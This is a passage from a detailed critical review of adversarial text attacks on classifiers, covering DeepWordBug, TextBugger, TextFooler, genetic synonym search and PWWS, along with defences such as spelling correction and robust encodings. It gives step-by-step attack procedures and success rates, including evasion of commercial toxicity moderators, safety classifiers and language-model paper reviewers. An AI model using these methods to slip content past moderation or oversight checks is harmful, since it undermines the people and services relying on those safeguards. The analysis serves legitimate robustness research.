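The largest decrease in the table is on AG's News, where Temporal Tail reduced accuracy by 76%. But these articles have only 41 words on average, so a budget of 30 words lets the program misspell nearly three quarters of the words in an average one. Gao and colleagues write that their texts are much longer than the number of words they changed. That is true of Enron, where 30 words are about 16% of an average email, but not of AG's News, and in DBPedia the share is still over half.

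The attack left the LSTM with 21.3% accuracy, close to the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four topics. This is about what one would expect if the misspellings had removed most of the information in the article, so it's hard to call them a small change that fools the model.

The average length of an AG's News article is also in doubt, because Gao and colleagues give it as 603 characters and Johnson and Zhang give it as 219. The two papers roughly agree on the number of words, and 41 English words could hardly fill 603 characters. If 219 is right, 30 edits changed about 14% of the characters, not 5%.

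The workshop version contains a stricter test, in which the program could misspell 20 words in film reviews that averaged 216 words, or about 9% of the text. Using the Combined score, it reduced a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy from 86.7% to 25.8%. Misspelling 20 random words left accuracy at 84.4%. Random guessing between the two labels would be right half the time, so the attack did more than remove information. The ranking selects words that support the correct label, and the remaining words tend to support the wrong one. This is better evidence for the method than the AG's News result, although the headline figure is less dramatic.

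### Enron

Temporal Tail reduced accuracy on Enron from 96.4% to 25.8%, a relative decrease of 73%. Combined reduced it by 50%, its smallest decrease on any of the eight datasets.

Random misspellings had an unusually large effect on Enron, reducing accuracy by 30%, compared with 20% for the gradient baseline. This is probably because unknown tokens were themselves a sign of spam in these emails, which may also explain some of DeepWordBug's success on Enron. If so, an attack that only adds unknown tokens would work by making legitimate emails look like spam, which doesn't help a spammer.

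The opposite puzzle arises on AG's News, where the random baseline reduced accuracy by only 1.3%. If it really misspelled 30 words in an article of 41, it's hard to believe that the LSTM could still recognise the topic almost as well from the remaining quarter. The baseline may have altered fewer words than the budget allowed. If so, the comparison overstates how much it helped to choose the words carefully. The film reviews don't raise this doubt, because 20 random misspellings in a review of 216 words could plausibly do little harm.

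### The gradient baseline

Gao and colleagues highlighted the gradient baseline because DeepWordBug beat it with much less information, but their table mistakenly understates the baseline's effect on AG's News. The gradient attack reduced accuracy from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative decrease of 46.4% (42 ÷ 90.5), but the table gives 10.13%. That is the correct figure for the Amazon star ratings in the row below, so someone probably copied it into the wrong row.

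The printed average of 16.46% includes the wrong figure. With the correct one, the eight decreases average 21.0%. DeepWordBug still wins easily, and against the word-level model all four of its scoring rules beat the gradient baseline on all eight datasets. But against the character-level model on Enron, the gradient baseline reduced accuracy to 69.0%, lower than any of the DeepWordBug rules did.

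The experiment supports the claim that DeepWordBug's scores beat one simple use of the gradient, but not a general claim about white-box attacks. The researchers argue that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance, and there are good reasons to think so. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, whereas a misspelling replaces the whole embedding with that of the unknown token. The baseline also used only the size of the gradient, so it could waste edits on words that counted against the correct label. A white-box attacker wouldn't have to accept these limits, and could also calculate Replace-1 without worrying about queries.

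Yoo and colleagues later made a similar comparison using synonyms instead of misspellings. Ranking words by replacing them with an unknown token or deleting them worked as well as ranking by gradients, or better, in 12 of 15 settings, but the advantage varied a lot. In attacks on Google's language model BERT with Yelp reviews and synonyms from WordNet, the success rate was 55.3% with the unknown-token ranking, 53.7% with gradients and 53.9% with a random order. With a different source of substitutes, the figures were 92.3%, 77.6% and 72.3%. Their program could keep replacing words until the label flipped or no words were left, so the order mattered less than it does under a fixed limit on edits.

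### Confident mistakes and retraining

A service could try to protect itself by rejecting any text that its classifier labels with low confidence. Gao and colleagues tested whether this would catch their altered texts. On Enron it mostly wouldn't, since they report that 90% of the altered emails got a wrong label with confidence above 0.9. That figure must refer only to emails that fooled the classifier, because the classifier was still 48.1% accurate under the same attack. For at least half of the altered texts in every dataset, confidence in the wrong label was at least 0.2 higher than a random guess would give.

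Retraining worked better. The researchers generated 20,000 altered texts from the training data and trained the model on these and the originals for ten rounds. Its accuracy on altered texts rose from about 12% to 62%, while its accuracy on normal texts fell slightly. A new attack aimed at the retrained model would be a harder test.

### Transfer to other models

To test DeepWordBug as a transfer attack, Gao and colleagues trained four kinds of word-level LSTM. Two processed the text in one direction and two in both. In each pair, one started from random embeddings and the other from GloVe, a public set of embeddings. The researchers attacked each model using the Combined score and a budget of 30, then gave the altered texts to the other models.

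The other models' accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. The researchers concluded that their method finds words that matter to the task and not just to one model. The unknown token must also have helped, because a misspelling that is missing from one model's dictionary is likely to be missing from another's. Misspellings are therefore probably more likely than synonyms to mislead a second model.

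However, all four models were similar LSTMs with word-level dictionaries, trained for the same task, and an attacker would rarely know that much about the target. Transfer from the LSTMs to the character-level network would have been a harder test, because the two don't share the unknown token.

### Dictionary size and newer models

Gao and colleagues trained four LSTMs with dictionaries of 5,000 to 20,000 words and found that dictionary size made almost no difference to how well the attack worked. This makes sense, because a larger dictionary adds embeddings for rarer real words, not for misspellings of common ones. To handle "boirng", a model would need either an entry for that misspelling or subword tokens.

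Tests on subword models give some idea of how much the attack depends on the unknown token. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of which of two answers to a question people prefer, used TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug on one such model, ModernBERT (2024). The attack changed the model's prediction for 25% of 1,416 test questions. Many of the predictions may have been easy to change, because the model was right only about 65% of the time before the attack, on a task where guessing gets 50%.

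The researchers then gave the same altered texts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that the attack had never queried. Its accuracy fell from about 69% to about 62%, a relative drop of 10.67%. The LSTMs lost far more in 2018, but this drop is still more than a third of GPT-4o's advantage over guessing. Texts in which the attacker had replaced words with synonyms reduced its accuracy by only 2.64%.

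## Whether misspelled text is a fair test

Gao and colleagues claim that the changes DeepWordBug makes to a text are "imperceivable", or nearly so, and that most readers can still understand the text. They didn't ask any readers, but their own data and earlier research on reading are enough to reject the first claim and give the second some support.

### How many words the budget covers

DeepWordBug is limited to 30 edits, enough to change most of a short article but much less of a long email. Dividing 30 by the length of the text gives the share of words that the program can misspell in each dataset.

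| Dataset | Share of words in the average text | Share in the median text |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74% | 75% |
| DBPedia | 55% | 54% |
| Amazon (both sets) | 36% | about 40% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 35% | 53% |
| Yelp (both sets) | 23% | about 30% |
| Enron | 16% | 20% |

The median describes a typical text better than the average does, because a few long texts pull the average up. Half of the Yahoo! texts have 57 words or fewer, so the program could misspell more than half the words in each. Swaps would halve all these figures, but the main results come from substitutions.

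Nobody could overlook misspellings in three quarters of the words in a news article, and few people would overlook 30 of them in an email. But the attack also fooled the classifier on many texts with a budget of only 5 misspellings, or 12% of the words in an average AG's News article. This less prominent result is better evidence that small changes can work.

Gao and colleagues anticipate the objection that readers can see the changes. They reply that the altered texts fit the formal definition of an adversarial example and keep the original meaning. The first part of this reply is weak because they cite the definition for images, and earlier in the paper they say that this definition can't be applied directly to text. The second part may well be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a text full of obvious typos can also keep its meaning.

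### Two emails

The two altered Enron emails that Gao and colleagues print show how much the damage varies. In one, the refinancing spam, the program changed only two of the 22 words shown.

The other email is a legitimate question about a gas system in Texas. The program misspelled 14 of its 23 words, turning "the east texas gas system to the carthage curve" into "the east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve". The LSTM's dictionary already lacked three of the other words ("objection", "mapping" and "opposed"), so about 17 of the 23 words reached it as unknown tokens. The model's confidence that the email was spam rose from 0.00 to 1.00. A colleague could probably work out the question, but would also wonder why it contained so many misspellings.

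### Misspellings as a sign of spam

The second email's classification changed from legitimate to spam. Gao and colleagues found that about 70% of the unknown tokens in the Enron collection occur in spam, which is a reason to expect more errors of this kind.

In the invented naive Bayes filter from the discussion of good-word attacks, an unknown token has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, if the filter has seen equal amounts of text from each class. Misspelling "cheap" replaces a weight of 1.10 with 0.85, which lowers the message's spam score by only 0.25. Misspelling "order", which has a weight of 0.69, raises the score slightly. Misspelling "meeting" in a legitimate email raises its score by 1.54. An LSTM doesn't simply add up weights, and the refinancing email shows that misspellings can still get spam through, but on average they make a message look more like spam.

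This bias would also explain why the random baseline reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 29.69% on Enron, compared with a median of 2.57% across the eight datasets. If half of the test emails were legitimate and all the additional errors were among them, random typos alone made the LSTM block more than half of the legitimate mail. Random edits reduced the accuracy of the character-level model, which has no unknown token, by only 10.56% on Enron, but 30 characters are also a much smaller part of an email than 30 words.

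The Enron result therefore can't show how well DeepWordBug would work for a spammer, because it doesn't include a separate success rate for spam. Gao and colleagues report results by class for one test, in which accuracy fell to 20% on negative texts but only to 60% on positive ones. They suggest that the bias of the unknown token may explain the difference.

### What research on reading supports

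To support the claim that people can read the altered texts, Gao and colleagues cite a finding that swapped letters slow readers by about 11%. Rayner, White and colleagues reported it in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (2006), after tracking the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences. About 40% of the words in the altered sentences had swapped letters.

| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
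|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The 11% applies only to swaps that leave a word's first and last letters in place. DeepWordBug can change any letter, as in "hte" and "texoam" in the gas email. It also alters short words, whereas Rayner and colleagues did not change words of four letters or fewer.

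A bigger problem is that DeepWordBug's main results come from random substitutions, which are much harder to read than swaps. Rayner and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which substituted letters made reading take two to four times as long. Most of its examples changed two letters in a word, such as "prkylem" for "problem", so a single substitution probably slows reading less, but 11% is almost certainly too low an estimate of the slowdown.

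The evidence on comprehension is more favourable. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, swapped letters in every word of five or more letters and gave the sentences to 20 younger and 20 older adults. They read more slowly but answered 94% of the comprehension questions correctly. When asked afterwards to circle any words they hadn't understood, 31 of the 40 circled none of the words with swapped letters. The experiment supports the claim that people can recover the meaning, at least after swaps. It doesn't test whether they would notice the swaps, because the instructions had warned them about mixed-up letters.

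### Correcting the spelling first

If readers can recover the original words, a spelling corrector might too. Gao and colleagues tested this on AG's News by running the text through a free Python spelling corrector before giving it to an LSTM. The last column of the table below shows how much of the lost accuracy the corrector restored.

| Edit to each selected word | Accuracy after attack | With corrector | Loss recovered |
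|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.28% | 82.07% | 92% |
| Swap two letters | 14.77% | 77.34% | 85% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.28% | 74.85% | 82% |
| Delete one letter | 14.06% | 62.43% | 65% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.90% | 54.54% | 56% |
| Delete two letters | 14.25% | 33.67% | 26% |

The attack lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 88.45% to 12%. This is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so on this LSTM the attack did more than remove information about the topic.

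A simple corrector undid most of the damage from one-letter edits. Insertions are the easiest to correct because all the original letters are still there, while deletions remove letters the corrector could have used. Gao and colleagues stress that deleting two letters keeps accuracy down at 34%. But deleting two letters removes half of a four-letter word, so "news" might become "ns". An attacker who damages words too much for the corrector to fix will also make many of them hard for people to read. Experiments on swapped letters therefore don't show that the text in the last row is readable.

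The test also favored the corrector because the researchers had built the misspellings to fool the LSTM without a corrector. An attacker who could query the combined system might have found edits that survive correction.

Gao and colleagues also replied that a corrector adds an enormous overhead because it can't process texts in batches. This is a limitation of the kind of corrector they used, and later defences did the same job with a small neural network or a table of words. Gao and colleagues also argued that attackers could abuse the corrector by hiding something in a deliberate misspelling, which the corrector would fix before the classifier saw it. This helps the classifier if the corrector restores the word that readers will see. The worry is more reasonable for a spam filter, because misspellings are evidence of spam and correction removes that evidence. A service could avoid this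 by giving the classifier both the original and the corrected text.

### Defences that expect an attack

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) built a stronger corrector and let the attacker search for edits that would get past it. Their corrector is a small recurrent network that guesses each word from its context, its first and last letters, and the letters in between, whatever their order. It therefore represents the two spellings "beautiful" and "beuatiful" identically. When it can't identify a word, it substitutes a neutral word such as "a".

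The attacker could change letters only inside words of four or more letters, a rule that goes back to research on jumbled text. Graham Rawlinson, whose 1976 thesis is the usual source for it, explains on the website of MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, that readers seem able to use middle letters even when they are in the wrong position. The attack tried every allowed edit until one changed the label. These are the accuracies on one-sentence film reviews:

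| Classifier | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level LSTM | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Character-level LSTM | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| BERT, retrained on attacked texts | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| BERT with an ordinary corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| BERT with the new corrector | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

A single edit inside one word is a much smaller change than DeepWordBug's 30 edits. In a brief check, human readers found the original sentiment in 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews and 49 of 50 unaltered ones. This is better evidence of a real weakness than the AG's News result.

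Retraining had looked more promising in the DeepWordBug experiments, but those didn't include a new attack on the retrained model. When Pruthi and colleagues attacked their own retrained model, the benefit almost disappeared, because what the model had learned didn't carry over to misspellings of other words.

They also found that the most accurate corrector wasn't the safest. One version used a second network, trained on more reviews, to correct words it didn't recognise. It got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the version that replaces those words with "a", yet BERT was slightly less accurate under attack with it (73.0% against 75.0%). Varied outputs help the attacker, because each distinct output is another chance to fool the classifier. If twenty misspellings of a word all become "a", the attacker has only one result to try. Pruthi and colleagues call this variety sensitivity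 and measure it as the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of misspellings.

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, then allowed the attacker one edit inside every word. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants under this rule. Across six tasks, BERT's average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 6.6%. With a version of Pruthi and colleagues' corrector, it fell from 78.2% to 35.3%.

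Their own defence doesn't try to guess the intended word. It works as follows:

1. Take the 100,000 most common words and link any two that share a possible misspelling. "At" and "aunt" are linked because "aut" could be either.
2. Sort the words into groups, mostly keeping linked words together.
3. Replace every word, and every misspelling of it, with the most common word in its group, then train BERT on the result.

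If all the words linked to a given word are in its group, no single edit can change what BERT receives. The price is that BERT can no longer distinguish "at" from "aunt". Jones and colleagues balance the two aims by scoring each possible grouping C:

Φ(C) = γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C)

Stab (stability) is higher when the misspellings of a word fall into fewer groups. Fid (fidelity) is higher when common words stay in separate groups. The researchers set γ, which controls the balance between the two, to 0.3.

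This leaves so few possible inputs for most sentences that a program can check all of them. Average worst-case accuracy was 71.3%, a guarantee that covers every allowed misspelling, not just those one search found. However, accuracy on normal text was 76.1%, about 10 points below ordinary BERT, and the service would have this lower accuracy even when nobody was attacking it. The guarantee also doesn't cover two edits in one word, added spaces, or changes to first or last letters, such as DeepWordBug's "che" for "the".

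### What was specific to dictionaries

Dictionary-based models replace words they don't recognize with an unknown token, which let DeepWordBug misspell words at random without checking the result. Models without a fixed dictionary of whole words avoid this problem, but they are still sensitive to misspellings. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, one edit lowered accuracy by 21 points for the word-level LSTM and by 45 points for BERT, which uses subword tokens. There are about 200 ways to insert a letter inside "beautiful". A word-level model turns nearly all of them into the same input, while a subword model may split each one differently, and the attacker needs only one that works. A random misspelling therefore does less damage to a subword model, but an attacker who can test many misspellings has more distinct inputs to try. Finding the right edit takes many queries, and Pruthi and colleagues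 acknowledge that a real attacker may get only a few.

### Misspellings and current models

People trying to get past a moderation system can use more than the four edits in DeepWordBug. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) catalogue attacks that include removing vowels ("dvrsrl ttcks"), joining words together, spelling them by sound, inserting symbols and using look-alike characters. They argue that such attacks are more realistic on social media than synonym substitution, because ordinary users can use them without knowing anything about the model.

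They applied each trick to random words and tested RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on toxic comments. Even with 80% of the words altered, phonetic spellings lowered its score by no more than about 10%. Inserted symbols lowered it by about 30% at that level, but by much less when fewer words were altered. Training on attacked texts helped, but the best results came from tests in which the defender knew which trick to expect.

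Classifiers still mislabel text with altered spacing or added symbols. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that a BERT-based classifier mislabelled 27% of Korean texts with altered pronunciation spellings, 35% of those with altered spacing and syllables, and 36% of those with added symbols and emojis. Without an error rate for unaltered text, it's unclear how many of these mistakes the alterations caused.

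Correcting text before classifying it remains a useful defence for such classifiers. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, found that six kinds of disguise changed 8.7% of its predictions. A program that replaced look-alike characters, closed up spaced-out words and undid similar disguises reduced this to 3.0%. The program had an advantage because its designers wrote it to undo the same changes they had applied.

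Evidence is mixed on large language models, which can also act as classifiers. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons in which GPT-4 was nearly as resilient to misspellings as people are. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found larger losses after altering one random letter in 10% of words. Their task closest to classification was answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. On it, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 83% to 88% with normal text and 72% to 81% with keyboard typos. In a smaller test of 100 such questions, a model with 70 billion parameters scored no lower on the altered text.

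The same typos reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 90.8% to 81.5%, averaged over four tasks. With its reasoning mode on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. But one of the four tasks is arithmetic, where a typo in a number can change the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues found that on this task, models were far more likely to switch to a wrong answer when a letter swap altered a number. A typo that changes the correct answer isn't a valid test, so the averages probably overstate how badly the models handle misspelled words.

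Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to misspellings that break words into unfamiliar fragments. Repairing the text beforehand worked poorly. On the yes-or-no questions, a spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard typos but slightly lowered accuracy after swaps. When a model was used to repair the text, accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Each test used only 100 questions, so the small differences may be due to chance.

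*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DeepWordBug to raise the scores that language models gave to scientific papers. The attack succeeded on between 81% and 91% of papers, depending on the model, with about 50 queries per paper. However, a rise of one point in the total of eight scores was enough to count as success. The attack also kept the best result from many attempts, so if a model's scores vary from one run to the next, some of the increase would have appeared without any misspellings. The average rise for GPT-4o was 4.4 points, or about half a point per score.

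Whether misspellings harm these models more than synonyms do depends on the task. In the *LFQA-HP-1M* tests, GPT-4o lost more accuracy to misspellings than to synonyms. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found the reverse when a language model graded students' answers. Typos made the grades less reliable, but synonyms did the most damage. Some of the synonyms changed an answer's meaning or broke its grammar, so the model may have been right to mark those answers down.

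## Synonym substitution and attacks on commercial services, 2018–2020

Researchers moved from misspellings to synonyms partly because a spelling corrector can't undo a change that leaves every word correctly spelled. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) compared their attack with earlier ones in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, but left out DeepWordBug because they thought a spell check would easily remove its changes. Another reason was that misspellings make sentences unnatural, an objection Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) raised in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. They set out to produce altered text that reads well and keeps its meaning.

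Synonyms also test a classifier differently from misspellings, because a synonym is usually in the model's vocabulary and has its own embedding. So if a model classifies "a terrible film" correctly but "a horrific film" incorrectly, the cause can't be that it has no embedding for "horrific".

Finding synonyms automatically is the hard part. Opposites often appear in similar contexts ("the best film of the year", "the worst film of the year"), so they tend to have similar embeddings. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an embedding space in which the nearest neighbour of "worst" is "better". An attack therefore needs constraints to reject unsuitable words, as well as a search method to choose which of the remaining words to try.

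### A genetic algorithm for synonyms

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built an attack that several later papers used as a benchmark. The attack takes its synonyms from GloVe embeddings adjusted by counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. The attacker needs access to the classifier's output scores.

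The program makes one change to a text as follows:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in the adjusted space and drop any at a distance of more than 0.5.
3. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, according to a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is.
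4. Submit the text with each of the four in turn, and keep the one that gives the highest confidence in the wrong label.

The program does this 60 times to the original text, producing 60 versions with one changed word each. If the best version gets the wrong label, the attack ends. Otherwise, the program keeps that version and creates 59 new ones. For each new version, it picks two parents, favouring those with a high confidence in the wrong label (selection). It builds a child by taking each word from one parent or the other at random (crossover), then changes one more word using the four steps above (mutation). It repeats this process for up to 20 generations.

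Suppose the original is "the acting was terrible and the plot was dull". One parent has "horrific" for "terrible" and the other has "storyline" for "plot". Their child has a one in four chance of inheriting both changes, and the mutation might then turn "dull" into "boring". The search can therefore combine changes that it found separately, but it needs many queries. Each mutation takes up to four queries and each generation has 60 versions to score, so a search that runs for all 20 generations submits about 6,000 texts.

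Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that labelled IMDB film reviews with 90% accuracy. They limited the reviews to 100 words and let the program change at most 20% of the words in each. It succeeded on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. When the program repeated the four steps without a population of competing versions, it succeeded on only 52%.

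They also tested textual entailment, in which a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The program could change only the second sentence, and at most a quarter of its words. These sentences averaged nine words, so it could usually change no more than two. It still succeeded on 70% of 500 examples.

In one altered review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive, though the review is still obviously negative. But the attack also replaced "considered" with "regarded" in "the one part I considered slightly funny", which made the phrase ungrammatical, so the language model had failed to filter out a word that didn't fit.

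Twenty volunteers labelled the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. This is good evidence that the alterations preserved sentiment, although Alzantot and colleagues give no figure for unaltered reviews, so it's unclear how many of the mismatches the attack caused. The evidence that the alterations preserved meaning is weaker. The volunteers compared each altered review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though the researchers call the difference small.

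A later genetic attack tried to control the quality of the text during the search. In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020) scored each version on how similar it was to the original in wording and meaning, and on how much it changed the classifier's confidence. Across three models, the attack succeeded on an average of 65.67% of one-sentence film reviews and 36.45% of IMDB reviews.

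### TextBugger against commercial services

TextBugger uses both misspellings and whole words. It also saves queries by looking for the most important sentences first:

1. Submit each sentence on its own. Discard those that get a different label from the whole text, and start with the one that gets the highest confidence.
2. Delete each word in that sentence in turn, and rank the words by how much the confidence falls.
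3. Prepare up to five altered forms of the highest-ranked word. For "foolish", these might be "f oolish" (an added space), "folish" (a missing letter), "fooilsh" (a swap), "fo0lish" (a look-alike character) and "silly" (a nearby word in the GloVe space).
4. Submit the text with each form and keep the one that lowers the confidence most. Go on to the next word until the label changes.

The program gives up if the text becomes too different from the original. To measure this, it uses Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole text into a list of numbers. For two such lists p and q, the cosine similarity is

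S(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The program requires a similarity above 0.8.

For a review with ten sentences of 20 words each, TextBugger needs about 40 queries if changing two words in the first sentence is enough: ten for the sentences, 20 for the words and up to five for each change. DeepWordBug would need 201 queries just to rank the words. But Li and colleagues reported times instead of query counts, and times also depend on how quickly a service responds.

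The table shows their results for IMDB reviews (sentiment) and Wikipedia comments (toxicity). The last column gives TextBugger's success rate after a Microsoft spelling service had corrected the altered texts.

| Service | Task | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words TextBugger changed | Seconds per text | Success after spell check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | Sentiment | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 33 | 22.2% |
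| IBM Watson | Sentiment | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 99 | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | Sentiment | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% | 23 | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | Sentiment | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% | 5 | 20.8% |
| Google Perspective | Toxicity | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 103 | 35.6% |
| ParallelDots | Toxicity | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 23 | 40.3% |
| Aylien | Toxicity | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 37 | 42.7% |

The researchers didn't control these services, which makes the results more convincing than tests on a laboratory model. On Amazon's service, TextBugger changed two or three of the roughly 216 words in a review. The average similarity score there was 0.97, as expected when almost 99% of the words are the same. The comparison with DeepWordBug mostly shows how useful feedback is, because DeepWordBug always altered 10% of the words and never checked whether an edit had helped.

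All these services returned confidence scores. For Perspective, which returns only a toxicity score, Li and colleagues in effect set the threshold at 50%, although a website could choose a lower one. The researchers reported their findings to the companies, which said they would fix the problem in the next version.

TextBugger's results provide little evidence about synonyms, because the program rarely used them. On the toxicity services it used look-alike characters most and whole-word replacements least. Some of the replacements weren't synonyms, such as "helled" for "hell" in one comment and "No" for "no" in a review. Synonyms did resist spelling correction, though, as researchers had expected. The spelling service corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, and Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could use more of them to get around it.

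They also tested the services on texts they had altered to fool their own models. On IMDB reviews, Amazon's service mislabelled between 19.0% and 25.1% of these, depending on the model, but it also mislabelled 24.7% of the unaltered reviews. The researchers don't mention excluding those already mislabelled reviews from the transfer test. Unless they did, the changes had no visible effect on Amazon's service.

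In a human study that was large for its time, Li and colleagues showed 500 original and 500 altered texts to 297 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. The participants correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. This is strong evidence of validity, but the study didn't test whether the altered texts kept their original meaning.

Participants also marked anything that looked wrong, and found 30.1% of the program's edits and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Added spaces were the easiest edits to find and whole-word replacements the hardest. Li and colleagues conclude that the edits are inconspicuous, but that is true only of a single edit. If a reader has a 30% chance of spotting each edit independently, they will spot at least one in 83% of texts with five edits.

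### How TextFooler works

TextFooler, the program that Jin and colleagues built, changes only whole words. Like TextBugger, it ranks them by deleting each one and measuring the drop in confidence. If deleting a word changes the label, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the word's score. It then skips very common words such as "the" and works down the ranking. For each word, it applies three filters to the possible replacements:

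- **Word similarity.** The program takes up to 50 of the nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding space and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
- **Part of speech.** A noun can replace only a noun, a verb only a verb, and so on.
- **Sentence similarity.** Universal Sentence Encoder must score the new text above a fixed threshold. The paper doesn't give the threshold's value.

The paper is also inconsistent about the last filter, which compares the new text with the original in the prose but with the latest altered version in the pseudocode. With the pseudocode version, small changes that each pass the test can add up to a large change in meaning.

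Jin and colleagues give an example from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Here is how the attack might proceed. The original sentence and the final replacements come from their paper, but the confidence scores and the rejected candidates are invented.

1. The classifier labels the sentence negative with a confidence of 0.90. Deleting each of the 12 words in turn gives the highest scores to "contrived" (0.90 − 0.61 = 0.29), "situations" (0.16) and "totally" (0.12).
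2. For "contrived", the embedding space offers "engineered", "fabricated", "concocted" and "contrivance". "Contrivance" fails the part-of-speech filter and "concocted" fails the sentence filter. The program submits the sentence with each of the other two. "Engineered" lowers the confidence to 0.72 and "fabricated" to 0.80, so it keeps "engineered".
3. Replacing "situations" with "circumstances" lowers the confidence to 0.58.
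4. For "totally", the program tries "utterly" (0.56) and "fully" (0.45). "Fully" makes the label positive, and the attack ends after 18 queries.

If several replacements had changed the label, the program would have chosen the one with the highest sentence similarity. The new sentence contains the phrases "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "fully estranged from reality". Most readers would still call it negative, so the change is valid. But it is milder than the original, because it replaces the criticism "contrived" with "engineered", which is hardly critical.

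### TextFooler's results on BERT

BERT was then among the most accurate text classifiers, and few attacks had targeted it. The table gives TextFooler's results on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The success rates follow from the accuracies, assuming the attack skipped texts that BERT had already mislabelled.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
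|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake or real news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Jin and colleagues write that their attack reduced the accuracy of almost all models to below 10% while changing less than 20% of the words. Their tables support this for entailment. For classification, accuracy fell below 10% in nine of 15 tests. When the target was BERT, it fell that far only on Yelp, and on AG's News the attack changed more than 20% of the words.

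In the news experiment, the researchers found it easy to make real news look fake but much harder to make fake news look real, which is what someone spreading false stories would want.

BERT's accuracy on one-sentence reviews fell to 11.5% when the program used the ranking, but only to 68.3% when it picked the same share of words in random order. Removing the sentence filter had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%, but it let through phrases like "very diction" in place of "very expressive".

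For the human check, two native speakers judged each of 100 altered film reviews. Their labels matched those for the originals 92% of the time, and they rated the grammar 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. They also scored each altered review's meaning as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91. These are good scores, but the reviews came from an attack on an LSTM, and Morris and colleagues soon disputed how well TextFooler preserves meaning.

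One of the TextFooler paper's examples of fluent output is probably human writing. The version labeled as the original has "cuts to the knot" and "face your scares", while the one labeled as the attack has "cuts to the core" and "face your fears". A reviewer would be far more likely to write the second version, so someone probably swapped the two. Jin and colleagues quote "the big metaphorical wave" from the second version to show how smooth TextFooler's sentences are.

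### WordNet and a better order

Ren and colleagues' attack, PWWS, takes synonyms from WordNet instead of an embedding space. Its main innovation is the order in which it replaces words. For each word, the program first finds the synonym that lowers the confidence most and records the drop, ΔP. It also measures the word's saliency, S, which is in effect DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score. The word's priority is

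H = ΔP × e^S / (sum of e^S over all the words)

The program therefore accounts for both how important the original word is and how much the available synonym would help. A word may be very important to the classifier but have no useful synonym. In practice, ΔP influences the order more than S does. A word with a saliency of 0.3 gets only e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 times the weight of a word with a saliency of 0.

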